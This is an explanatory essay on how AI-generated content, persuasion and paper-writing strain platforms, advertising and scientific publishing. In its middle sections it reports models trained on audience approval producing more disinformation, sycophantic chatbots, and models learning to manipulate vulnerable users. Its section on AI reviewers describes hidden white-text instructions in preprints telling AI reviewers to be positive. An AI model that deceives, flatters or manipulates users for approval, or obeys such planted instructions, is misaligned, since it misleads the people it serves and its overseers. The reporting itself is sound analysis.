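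The most widely quoted estimate for music is a projection by CISAC, the international body for organisations that collect creators' royalties, and the consultancy PMP Strategy. They project that nearly 25% of music creators' revenue will be at risk by 2028, as much as €4 billion. Revenue at risk may not all be lost, and both CISAC and Deezer, which took part in the study, have an interest in stronger protection for musicians. Deezer says AI has had minimal effect on royalties on its own service because it does not pay for fraudulent streams or recommend AI tracks.

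Writers who work on commission can lose income even when AI articles get almost none of readers' attention. Graphite says a company may pay hundreds of dollars for a human-written article. If the company publishes an AI article instead, the writer loses that fee whether or not anyone reads it, so AI's share of supply matters more for these writers than for musicians paid by the stream. Half of new articles are AI-written, but that share overstates how much work writers have lost, because companies would never have commissioned most of those articles at the prices human writers charge.

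### Labels, filters, pay rules and removal

The mildest response is to label AI content. Deezer has labelled AI music since June 2025, and TikTok is expanding its automatic labels. Most people cannot recognise AI music by ear, so labels help them act on their own preferences. In Deezer's 2026 survey, 80% of respondents wanted labels on AI music. But labelling does not change the ranking, so a feed can keep promoting a labelled video as long as people watch it.

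Filters go further by removing AI content for users who ask. Pinterest has introduced them, and Deezer plans to add a switch by the end of 2026 that removes AI tracks from search results. Only 41% of streaming users in the survey said they would like to filter out fully AI-generated music. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) criticises platforms that leave curation to users. When users like or share an AI video, perhaps without recognising it as AI, the algorithm shows more of them.

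The same platforms often pay for what they are trying to limit. According to *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, TikTok's rewards programme is open to accounts with at least 100,000 views in the past 30 days and pays mainly for virality. Paying for views encourages people to find cheap ways of getting them, even if the platform labels AI content. Changing who gets paid addresses this more directly than labelling does. Deezer withholds royalties for fraudulent streams, and Paste reports that Tidal, another streaming service, no longer pays for AI songs. These rules cannot deter people who make their money elsewhere, such as sellers of dubious health supplements who advertise with AI videos.

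Platforms can also delete AI content or refuse to host it. Bandcamp, which sells music directly to fans, has banned AI tracks. Venable describes a streaming platform that removed more than 75 million spam tracks in 12 months. In July 2026, Deezer said it would delete AI tracks used for fraud, along with any that nobody had streamed for six months. Deleting unplayed tracks shrinks the catalogue but hardly changes what people hear. It also gives uploaders a reason to have a bot play each track occasionally, so the rule works only if Deezer can detect a few fake plays.

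Every rule that singles out AI content depends on detecting it, and detectors are much better for music than for text. Deezer reports that its detector wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 human tracks, which would mean at most nine mistakes on a day with 90,000 human uploads. Graphite's text detectors wrongly flagged 1.4% to 1.8% of human articles, which would mean 1,200 to 1,700 mistakes in 90,000 articles. A platform might accept that error rate when surveying the web, but not when deciding who gets paid.

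A single accusation can do serious harm. In October 2026, as Visokay and colleagues recount, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review because a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-written. The author denies having used AI. Even for music, detection may not keep working. Deezer's detector looks for traces that particular AI models leave in the sound, and people who lose money when their tracks are flagged have a reason to remove those traces. The error rates come from Deezer itself, which sells the detector to other companies.

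*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) describes a rule that YouTube introduced in July 2025 against "mass-produced and repetitious" content. The rule applies whether a person or an AI made the video, so it leaves room for good videos made with AI and covers repetitive ones made by hand. But repetition is harder to spot when variety takes little effort, and an AI system can make a thousand versions of a video that all look slightly different.

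## What AI systems do when trained to win an audience

Platform data rarely show whether the average AI item gets more attention than the average human one, because services such as Deezer treat the two differently. Advertising offers fairer comparisons, since advertisers pay for results and often test AI and human work under the same conditions.

### Clicks on AI-made advertisements

In a field test on Google's display network, which places banners on websites and in apps, ads that AI created from scratch had a click rate 19% higher than a human expert's. The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* reports that ads did much worse if AI had only edited a human design. If the 19% gain and the 31% loss from labeling simply multiply, a labeled AI ad would get about 18% fewer clicks than the human one.

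*AI in disguise* (2025) also suggests that looking human-made helps. It analysed more than 16 billion ad impressions from over 7,000 advertisers. Ads with AI-generated images got more clicks than ads with human-made images, but only if they did not look AI-generated. People associated intense colours with AI and large faces with human work, although the AI images had larger faces.

The lead of AI ads over human ads may be smaller than the raw figures suggest. The Hans India's *Harvard-backed study of 500 million ad impressions* reports that on Taboola, an advertising platform, AI ads had a click rate of 0.76% and human ads 0.65%. The gap narrowed after statistical adjustment, and Taboola described the two as broadly similar.

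AI did better when a second model helped choose among its images. *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence to Create Visual Content in Digital Advertising* describes a system that generated pictures for an outdoor-activities company and selected those it predicted would attract the most clicks. INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* reports that the selected pictures had an average click rate of 0.98% in a live Instagram campaign, compared with 0.65% for a professional designer's. AI images optimised for beauty got 0.78%, so much of the lead seems to have come from optimising for clicks. But this was one campaign, and a different designer might have done better.

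If AI made half of all ads, even a 19% lead would raise its share of clicks only slightly, from 50% to 54%.

### Training a model on clicks

Meta has used clicks to train a language model to write ads. Advertisers on Facebook often test several wordings of an ad while keeping the picture and target audience the same. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, used these tests to train a reward model that predicts which wording will get more clicks. They then trained the language model, AdLlama, to write text that the reward model scores highly. Gao and colleagues had shown that too much of this kind of training can make results worse, and Jiang and colleagues included the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. They also had to penalise length because the model tended to write overly long ads.

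In a ten-week test in 2024, Meta randomly assigned nearly 35,000 American advertisers to get suggestions from either AdLlama or an earlier model that imitated a set of curated ads. Advertisers with AdLlama had a click rate of about 3.3%, compared with 3.1% for the others, a relative increase of 6.7%. A difference that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if the two models were equally good.

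Training on clicks increased clicks in the test, but both models were AI, and neither was compared with a human copywriter. Jiang and colleagues describe clicks as a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to give a clear training signal. Their results cover clicks and the number of ad versions that advertisers created, but not purchases or the accuracy of the ads.

### Moloch's Bargain

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, did check for harmful side effects, though with a simulated audience. They had two small models, 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign speeches for congressional candidates and social media posts about news stories. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source material.

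A model wrote two versions of a text about each of 1,024 products, candidates or stories, and an audience of 20 personas chose between them. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played all 20 personas from short character sketches, such as one of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. In the first training method, the model learned to write more like the version the majority preferred. In the second, called text feedback, it also learned to predict what each persona thought of the two versions. El and Zou then compared each trained model with the same model before training, using new material, and had GPT-4o check the texts for particular harms.

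El and Zou's abstract links a 6.3% increase in sales to a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training runs. The 6.3% came from training Llama with the first method, and deceptive marketing rose by only 5.7% in that run. The election figures pair one model's gain with the other's harms. Their abstract for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML repeats both pairings. The 6.3% increase means that the audience chose the trained model's pitch 56.3% of the time, when a tie would be 50%, not that customers bought more in total.

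The following results all come from text feedback, with each gain beside the harms from the same run.

| Task | Model | Win rate, points above 50% | Share of texts that GPT-4o flagged, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation: 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation: 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation: 5.70% → 7.23%; populism: 26.69% → 29.87% |
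| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation: 5.08% → 6.41%; populism: 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation: 1.66% → 4.79%; unsafe encouragement: 1.60% → 1.86% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation: 7.78% → 5.53%; unsafe encouragement: 0.98% → 1.37% |

The largest increase was in Qwen's social media disinformation, which rose 189%, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. Llama's disinformation on the same task fell. The sales results may be mostly noise, since they amount to three or four extra pitches per thousand, and GPT-4o's figure for the untrained Llama varied between 1.76% and 2.54% over three checks.

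The names of the harms also cover more than the tests measured. The disinformation test checked only whether a text contained figures that were not in the source. It would catch a post that gave a death toll of 80 when the source gave at least 78, but miss a false accusation that contained no numbers. The populism test checked for phrases such as "take back" and "fight for the people", which many voters would not consider harmful.

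Most of the gain must have come from changes that the tests did not flag, such as a livelier style. Even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a certain defeat into a certain win, Llama would have gained only 0.3 points in sales, but it gained 5.9. On the same assumption, Qwen's invented figures could account for at most 3.1 of its 7.5 points on social media. A developer might therefore be able to filter out the misleading texts and keep most of the advantage, which makes the trade-off look easier to avoid.

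El and Zou repeated the experiment with personas defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models won again, and misrepresentation and populism rose again. But on average, election disinformation did not change and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

With both audiences, training on text feedback brought the models closer together in how often their social media posts contained invented figures. The share of such posts ranged from 1.7% to 7.8% before training and from 4.8% to 5.7% after. Perhaps the simulated audience liked a certain amount of invented detail, and training moved each model up or down toward that amount. If so, the harm depends on what the audience rewards and how the model behaved beforehand, and competition does not always make it worse.

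A simulated audience may be easier to fool than a real one, because it cannot look up a claim or return a disappointing product. El and Zou tested one of their 12 main training runs, Llama's text-feedback sales run, on people recruited online. These recruits preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. Only 38 people made those choices, judging 49 pairs of descriptions, so the result is less certain than if all 925 choices had been independent. The test also does not show whether people would reward invented facts, since few of the descriptions in that run had any.

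Each training run took only an hour or two on a single graphics processor, so almost any company could do the same. Larger models might win honestly more often, or they might deceive in ways that are harder to detect. We can't tell which from two small models whose results on social media differed. OpenAI's service blocked training on the election task but allowed the other two, and anyone who downloads an open model can train it without that safeguard.

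### How AI wins an argument

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested several leading models against skilled human persuaders, a comparison that AdLlama and El and Zou's models didn't face. Participants chatted by text for about 15 minutes without being told whether their partner was human. In three of the four experiments, they rated their agreement with a British policy out of 100 before and after the chat. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

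Compared with a chat about a neutral subject, AI moved opinions by about 13 points, the debaters by 8.3, and professional canvassers by 6.9. In a fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and canvassers raised it by 7 pence, although the canvassers' true effect could plausibly have been from 2 to 12 pence. Canvassers usually speak to people, so a written contest may not have shown them at their best.

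AI's main advantage seems to be how much information it can deliver. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it. The restriction also cut AI's checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, differences in the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were.

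The claims did not have to be true to persuade people, since the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. Whether participants thought their partner had made things up had almost nothing to do with how many of its claims were wrong. Training a model to persuade would therefore reward it for making more claims, and the audience would do little to keep them accurate. This evidence is more worrying than that in *Moloch's Bargain* because it comes from real people rather than simulated ones.

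Developers can require accuracy even when audiences do not. In Costello, Pelrine and colleagues' *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), nearly 4,000 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with an AI that argued for or against it. Both versions changed people's beliefs substantially. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies. But nobody had trained that model to win over an audience. El and Zou's models also had instructions to stick to the facts, and most made up more after such training, so an instruction alone may not be enough when training rewards success.

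### Being heard and being believed

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to a conversation, but most political messages and videos have to attract an audience first. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, "receive" and "accept". Making 37 claims in a conversation helps with acceptance, but it does not stop anyone from scrolling past. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive in a conversation than in a single written message, a format closer to what people see in a feed.

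In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) compared covert and open persuasion in an experiment with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 21 points. The shifts were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations.

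The covert chatbot had to wait for users to raise its subject, and people may seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot. It might have more influence on subjects that users raise every day, such as their health or what to buy. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into a debate.

Campaigns that tried AI conversations in the 2026 American midterm elections had trouble getting voters to start them. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a campaign whose chatbot got replies from 1.7% of the voters it texted. If each voter who replied moved by 13 points, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, average opinion among everyone texted would move by only 0.2 points. Most of that would fade, since AI's effect in those experiments fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over a median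 of ten months. Human canvassers, at 6.9 points per conversation, would have the same initial effect if 3.2% of people talked to them. AI can make up for a low response rate by contacting many more people, but only until they start to ignore or block the messages.

Tadepalli also points out that Republicans accounted for about 90% of spending on AI-generated ads, yet Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence that the ads failed, because they may have helped Republicans a little in a bad year. It also doesn't test AI conversation. The low reply rate is better evidence of a barrier, though it comes from a single campaign.

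AI is demonstrably better than expert humans at persuading willing strangers by text, and at least as good as professionals at winning clicks on some kinds of ads. The claim that it can also make news, comedy or drama that holds people longer than good human work does is still mostly an assumption. Banner ads and fifteen-minute debates are poor guides to that, because a banner needs only a moment's interest and a debate starts with a listener who has agreed to take part.

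### Chatbots that aim to please

A chatbot has its user's attention from the start, because the user opened the conversation. Its developer still needs some measure of whether it is doing well, and users provide two for free through their ratings and the time they spend chatting.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, three days after releasing it. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily, even when they were angry or about to do something rash. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

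Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. The episode shows that users in a trial can approve of an update despite a fault that becomes obvious within days. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, it is unclear how much of the problem came from user ratings.

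Experiments help explain why people approve of sycophantic answers. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had people talk to an AI about personal conflicts. Those who got sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated the answers as better and were more willing to use the model again. Kleinberg and colleagues suggested that return visits are a better guide to what people want than the length of a visit, but here people were more willing to return to the model that gave the more harmful answers.

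Time spent is just as easy to optimise. Chai, a company that runs a chatbot app, trained a reward model on signs of user engagement and used it to discard replies likely to end the conversation. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues report in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) that this made conversations up to 70% longer and raised retention by more than 30%. The chatbot's model had only 6 billion parameters. The increases could mean that the chatbot became better company, or that users formed a habit they would rather not have.

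Harm can also be concentrated in a few people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models to win approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. A developer who checked a random sample of 100 users would find two such users on average, and none about 13% of the time. Average satisfaction would not reveal the problem either, because the manipulated users gave high ratings.

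## Publications and citations when AI can write papers

Unlike a video, which earns nothing unless somebody watches it, a research paper can help its author's career even if hardly anyone reads it. Hiring committees see it on a list of publications, and each citation adds to a count whether or not the citing author read past the abstract. AI can therefore raise a scientist's publication and citation counts by helping to produce papers that journals accept or other papers cite, even if few people read them.

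### Why committees count

Committees count papers because they can't read them all. If 200 people apply for a post and each lists 20 papers, reading all 4,000 at an hour each would take one person about two years. Members may also be unable to judge work outside their field.

Some of the counts that institutions use to judge research began with other purposes. Eugene Garfield, an information scientist, launched the Science Citation Index in the 1960s so that researchers could trace how later papers had used earlier ones. He used the impact factor, the average number of citations a journal's recent articles receive in a year, to help choose which journals to cover. In 2005 the physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed the h-index, a score for individual scientists. A scientist has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale*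 (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025) argues that as science grew larger and more specialised, institutions relied more on proxies like these, which quickly became targets.

### Split papers, citation rings and paper mills

Scientists learned to raise their publication and citation counts long before AI could write papers. The simplest way is to split one study into several papers, which researchers call salami slicing. Three thin papers count three times as much as one full paper, and each can cite the other two.

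Researchers can also trade citations. Italy offers unusually good evidence because a 2010 reform changed the incentive at a known time. It required candidates for promotion to professor to reach minimum scores, many based on publications and citations. Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019), in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, found that after the reform, the share of citations to Italian papers that came from within Italy rose more than the equivalent share in comparable countries. They attribute this to self-citation and to groups of colleagues citing one another. The comparison with other countries makes this explanation more convincing, but a country's research can turn inward for other reasons.

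Paper mills go further and sell mass-produced or fabricated papers, sometimes by selling individual author slots. Brokers help get the papers into journals. Richardson and colleagues looked for signs of this trade at *PLOS ONE*, a large journal that names the editor who handled each article. Using statistical tests, they flagged 45 editors, 0.25% of the journal's total, who had handled 1.3% of its articles but 30.2% of those it later retracted. They flagged editors partly for links to retracted articles, so the group's share of retractions was bound to be somewhat high. But 25 of the 45 had also written articles that the journal retracted, and one group of them had sent most of their own submissions to each other.

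Removing corrupted journals from the databases that universities rely on has not stopped paper mills. Richardson and colleagues followed one business that guarantees publication in the journals listed on its website. The list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. Of the journals on the 2020 list that were in the Scopus database, Scopus later removed a third, compared with 0.5% of all its active journals. The business replaced them with others. Some of its journals published articles far outside their subject, including one on roasting hazelnuts in a journal about HIV/AIDS care.

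The number of suspected paper-mill articles has doubled every 1.5 years, while the total number of publications has doubled every 15. At those rates, suspected articles increase tenfold in five years, while total publications increase by about a quarter. The paper-mill figure includes only articles that investigators have flagged. Better detection could make the growth look faster than it was, and experts believe that most such articles remain undiscovered.

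Paper mills were able to grow without AI. Richardson and colleagues also mapped 2,213 articles that shared images with other articles, a sign that the studies did not happen as described. Nearly four-fifths appeared from 2016 to 2020, before ChatGPT was released. Journals had retracted only about a third of the articles.

### More papers per scientist

AI now helps both honest researchers and paper mills write faster. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed 2.1 million preprints, papers that researchers post online before a journal accepts them. They flagged preprints whose abstracts showed signs of AI writing, then compared each author's output before and after their first flagged preprint with the output of similar authors who had none. They excluded papers from the core fields of AI to avoid mistaking the boom in AI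 research for an effect of AI writing.

Output rose by 36% among adopters on arXiv, which covers subjects including mathematics, physics and computer science. It rose by 53% on the biology site bioRxiv and by 60% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities. The increase was between 43% and 89% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, and between 24% and 46% for those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. We would expect this pattern if AI saves the most work for people writing in a second language.

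AI may not have caused the whole increase. An author can be identified as an adopter only by submitting a paper, so authors have more chances to be identified in years when they submit more. Kusumegi and colleagues say they have not identified a causal effect. Their data end in June 2024 and don't cover the much more capable systems that came later.

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) covers 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI in their research published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. With AI, the range of topics scientists studied was 4.6% narrower, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22% less. One plausible reason is that AI works best where data are plentiful, which draws researchers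 to the same questions.

The study covers several decades, so much of the AI in it is data-analysis tools rather than chatbots. The gains for individuals also partly reflect which scientists adopt AI. A well-funded laboratory with good data can probably publish more even without AI, and is also more likely to have the staff and computers that AI requires. The threefold gap therefore does not mean that a scientist who adopts AI will triple their output.

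Kusumegi and colleagues also found that AI adopters were 12% more likely to cite books, and that the works they cited were newer and slightly less famous. This can be true alongside the narrowing, because each scientist may read more widely while scientists as a group crowd into fewer topics. Searching for literature with a chatbot is also a different activity from analysing data with machine learning.

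Researchers can use one formula to produce many papers from a public dataset. *Explosion of formulaic research articles* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) examined papers that used NHANES, an American health survey, to link a single factor to a disease. Researchers published about four such papers a year from 2014 to 2021, but 190 between January and early October 2024. Of 28 links with depression, only 13 remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of links tested. Without such a correction, someone who tests 100 factors unrelated to a disease can expect about five to look significant, and could write a paper on each.

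AI makes it easy to fill in such a template, but the main evidence that it caused this surge is the timing. NHANES data were already free and ready-made software could already process them, so a paper mill could have found the same template without a language model.

### arXiv's cap on submissions

arXiv does not put papers through peer review, but volunteer moderators check that each one is suitable. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that it received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. Had submissions kept growing at their earlier rate, the 2026 figure would have been about 24,700.

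It is unclear how much of the extra 15,700 or so is due to AI writing. Part of the growth comes from papers about AI. According to Avasthi (2026), submissions in arXiv's AI category rose more than sixfold over the two years, much faster than the total. A booming field would produce more papers even if nobody used AI to write them. But according to Gault (2026), moderators also reported more "thin papers of narrow scope", more salami slicing and more dense AI-written text. arXiv had already restricted review articles in computer science, required new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, and announced one-year bans for people who submit AI slop.

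On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited every submitter to two new papers a month and three under consideration at a time. Rejected papers count toward the limit. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and decides what to expect of authors who use AI. Submissions rose anyway. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 in October.

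That record is weak evidence that the cap failed. October has an extra day, and submissions per day rose by only about 1%. Without the cap, they might have risen faster. The cap is meant to save moderators' time, so the total is also a poor measure of its success. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, blamed a relatively small proportion of authors for submitting many low-quality papers. If the cap stops those authors, honest papers could get through faster even while the total grows. A better test would be how long moderators take and how many papers they reject.

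But the cap is easy to avoid. It applies only to the person who submits the paper, not to co-authors, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns submitting. Avasthi points out that a paper mill can do the same, while a student posting thesis chapters may have to wait. She also defends thin papers, since a negative result or a single figure with its data may help another laboratory long before a full paper would appear. As her objection shows, length and frequency are poor tests of quality, because a short paper with real data may be worth more than a long one with none.

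### How polished writing lost its value as a signal

Editors and reviewers have always used shortcuts to decide which papers deserve close attention, and good writing was one of them. It worked as a signal, a visible feature from which others can infer hidden quality because it is harder to produce without that quality. Someone who had spent two years on a problem could usually explain it better than someone who had not.

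Suppose half of all submissions come from careful researchers and half from careless ones. If 80% of the careful papers and 20% of the careless ones are polished, a polished paper has an 80% chance of being careful work. If AI raises those proportions to 95% of careful papers and 90% of careless ones, the chance falls to 51%, barely better than picking at random.

The same change increases the work of checking. Out of 1,000 submissions, an editor who reads only the polished ones used to have 500 to read. If AI also doubles submissions to 2,000, the editor has 1,850 to read. Writing a paper now takes much less effort, but checking whether it is right takes as much time and skill as before.

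Kusumegi and colleagues found that more complex writing was associated with a higher chance of reaching a peer-reviewed journal or conference among papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference.

This does not mean that AI polishing makes research worse. Researchers with weaker results may rely on AI more heavily, and AI tends to write complex prose. Publication is also only a rough measure of quality, especially for the preprints that had been online for only a few months. But editors can stop trusting polished prose without knowing the cause.

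Kusumegi and colleagues expect editors and reviewers to rely more on an author's reputation and institution. Reputation is harder to fake than prose, but relying on it favours people who already have it. Scientists who write in a second language could then lose much of the benefit they had gained from AI.

### When AI writes the reviews

Overloaded reviewers can also have AI write their reviews. Liang and colleagues (2024) estimated that AI had written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews for several AI conferences held after ChatGPT's release. In November 2025, the AI-detection company Pangram estimated that 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were entirely AI-written.

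Some authors have started hiding instructions to AI reviewers in their papers. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* found 17 preprints that told AI reviewers to be positive, using methods such as white text on a white background. Human readers would not notice these instructions, so their only purpose was to raise the papers' review scores.

*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) argues that developers have been training AI reviewers for the wrong task. Many systems learn to produce the text or score that a human reviewer would have given. But human reviewers are short of time and rely on shortcuts, so a system that copies them perfectly also copies their mistakes. The paper cites research in which faulty reasoning had little effect on the reviews that automatic systems generated. At NeurIPS 2024, another AI conference, an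 AI assistant checked authors' answers to a list of good practices. It improved compliance, but authors could get past it with invented justifications.

Their model shows how a shortage of checking weakens the link between a paper's score and its value. Let *T* be the paper's true value and Δ an error that affects reviewers when they judge by appearances. If checking settles a fraction *q* of the judgement, the score is *T* + (1 − *q*)Δ. When the error is independent of true value, the correlation between score and value is:

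ρ = 1/√(1 + (1 − *q*)²*r*)

Here *r* is the variance of the error divided by the variance of true value. Reviewers can check every claim if claims arrive no faster than reviewers can handle them. At twice that rate, *q* falls to one half.

The formula applies when reviewers partly check every paper. If they check some papers fully and others not at all, the factor (1 − *q*)² becomes 1 − *q*, and the correlation falls faster. The table gives the correlation in both cases for *r* = 1, where error and true value vary equally.

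| Claims relative to checking capacity | Fraction checked | Correlation, every paper partly checked | Correlation, some papers fully checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Twice | 50% | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Four times | 25% | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Ten times | 10% | 0.74 | 0.73 |

Even with no checking, the correlation would be 0.71, so a flood of papers alone would not make scores worthless. The greater danger is that authors change what they do. In the model, each author divides their effort between research that would survive a check and making the paper look good. If a fraction *e* goes to research, the author's payoff is *f*(*e*) + (1 − *q*)γ(1 − *e*), where *f* is the return on research and γ measures how well authors can improve a paper's appearance.

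Suppose *f*(*e*) is 2*e* − *e*². The best choice is *e* = 1 − (1 − *q*)γ/2, or zero if that is negative. With half of everything checked (*q* = 1/2) and γ = 1, authors put three-quarters of their effort into research. If AI raises γ to 3, they put in only a quarter. If the fraction checked then falls to a quarter, they put no effort into research.

You et al. call this collapse a "mathematical inevitability" if claims and the ease of imitation keep growing exponentially while checking capacity stays fixed. Their conclusion also assumes that researchers have no wish to do good work for its own sake, a motive that restrained the drift in Braganza's simulations, and that they face no penalty if someone exposes them later. But AI can increase checking capacity, and You et al. want to use it for that. Their proposed systems would match each claim to its evidence, run the paper's code, repeat experiments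 with different random settings and look for conditions in which a result fails. Human reviewers would then weigh the results.

AI can also help reviewers without replacing them. In a randomised experiment at ICLR 2025, an AI system gave some reviewers private suggestions for making their reviews clearer and more specific, and 27% of those reviewers revised their reviews. Randomisation makes this better evidence of an effect than most studies of AI in science provide, but a more specific review can still miss a false result.

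### Theorems that a computer can check

In mathematics, AI has produced important discoveries and a means of checking them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* how Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs on November 23, 2026, that VP ≠ VNP, a question open since the late 1970s. The result concerns the determinant and the permanent, two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. The two look almost alike, but the number of additions and multiplications needed for the determinant grows only polynomially with the table's size. The AI systems proved that no method can compute the permanent with only polynomial growth. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called it, for now, the year's most important result in his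 field.

On December 2, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, the problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a certain infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of that space into itself. Claude found an operator that does not. A committee that only counted papers would give this paper the same credit as one of the formulaic NHANES articles.

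Both results have versions that a computer can check. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so elegant prose and a famous name make no difference. People still have to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, but that is usually far less work than checking the whole argument. You et al. note that a major proof can take experts months to check. A formal version shifts most of that work to the author or the author's AI.

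A proof checker can verify that a theorem is correct, but not that it is important. An AI system could produce a million correct theorems that nobody needs, and a university that rewarded researchers for the number of formally checked theorems they submitted would soon receive many of this kind.

### Judging which research is worth doing

Deciding what to study requires a different kind of judgement, and no such checker exists for it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI could make this judgement. Experienced AI safety researchers scored AI-written research proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The test used 92 pairs of proposals for which researchers had expressed a clear preference and strong confidence. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other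 human researchers.

Random guessing on 92 pairs would typically score within about five points of 50%. A score of 60% is a little less than twice that distance above chance, and because it is the best of many models' scores, it probably reflects luck as well as skill. In November 2026, Sarah Wang reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that two other newer models had scored near chance. The rerun used too few pairs to prove that models' judgement is getting worse, but it gives no sign that general progress in AI has improved it.

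People found the task hard too. Their estimated agreement before discussion was only 53%, and the 77% comes from pairs chosen because researchers had clear opinions about them. Agreement also doesn't show which proposals would work, since nobody carried them out. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that Fable 5 used little computation and could not search the web. More time might improve both scores.

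Other tests have a similar difficulty. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 1,099 research proposals from ICLR submissions and labelled them with reviewers' soundness scores. A model that does well may therefore have learned reviewers' habits as well as what makes research sound. *IdeaTaste* (2026) measures whether AI can anticipate what researchers will study next, so an AI idea that no later paper matches could still be good. But experts who did not know where the ideas came from judged unmatched AI proposals less feasible and less likely to succeed than unmatched human papers.

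AI does much better when experiments quickly produce measurable results. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026) gave AI systems and 24 recruited experts eight open-ended AI research tasks. Both groups chose experiments and interpreted the results, while the same kind of coding agent ran the experiments. The experts had read up on their subject beforehand and could not use AI to make the choices. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task. AI can therefore show good research judgement when it can use results to correct its choices, but nobody has shown that it can choose well among proposals whose value may take years to emerge.

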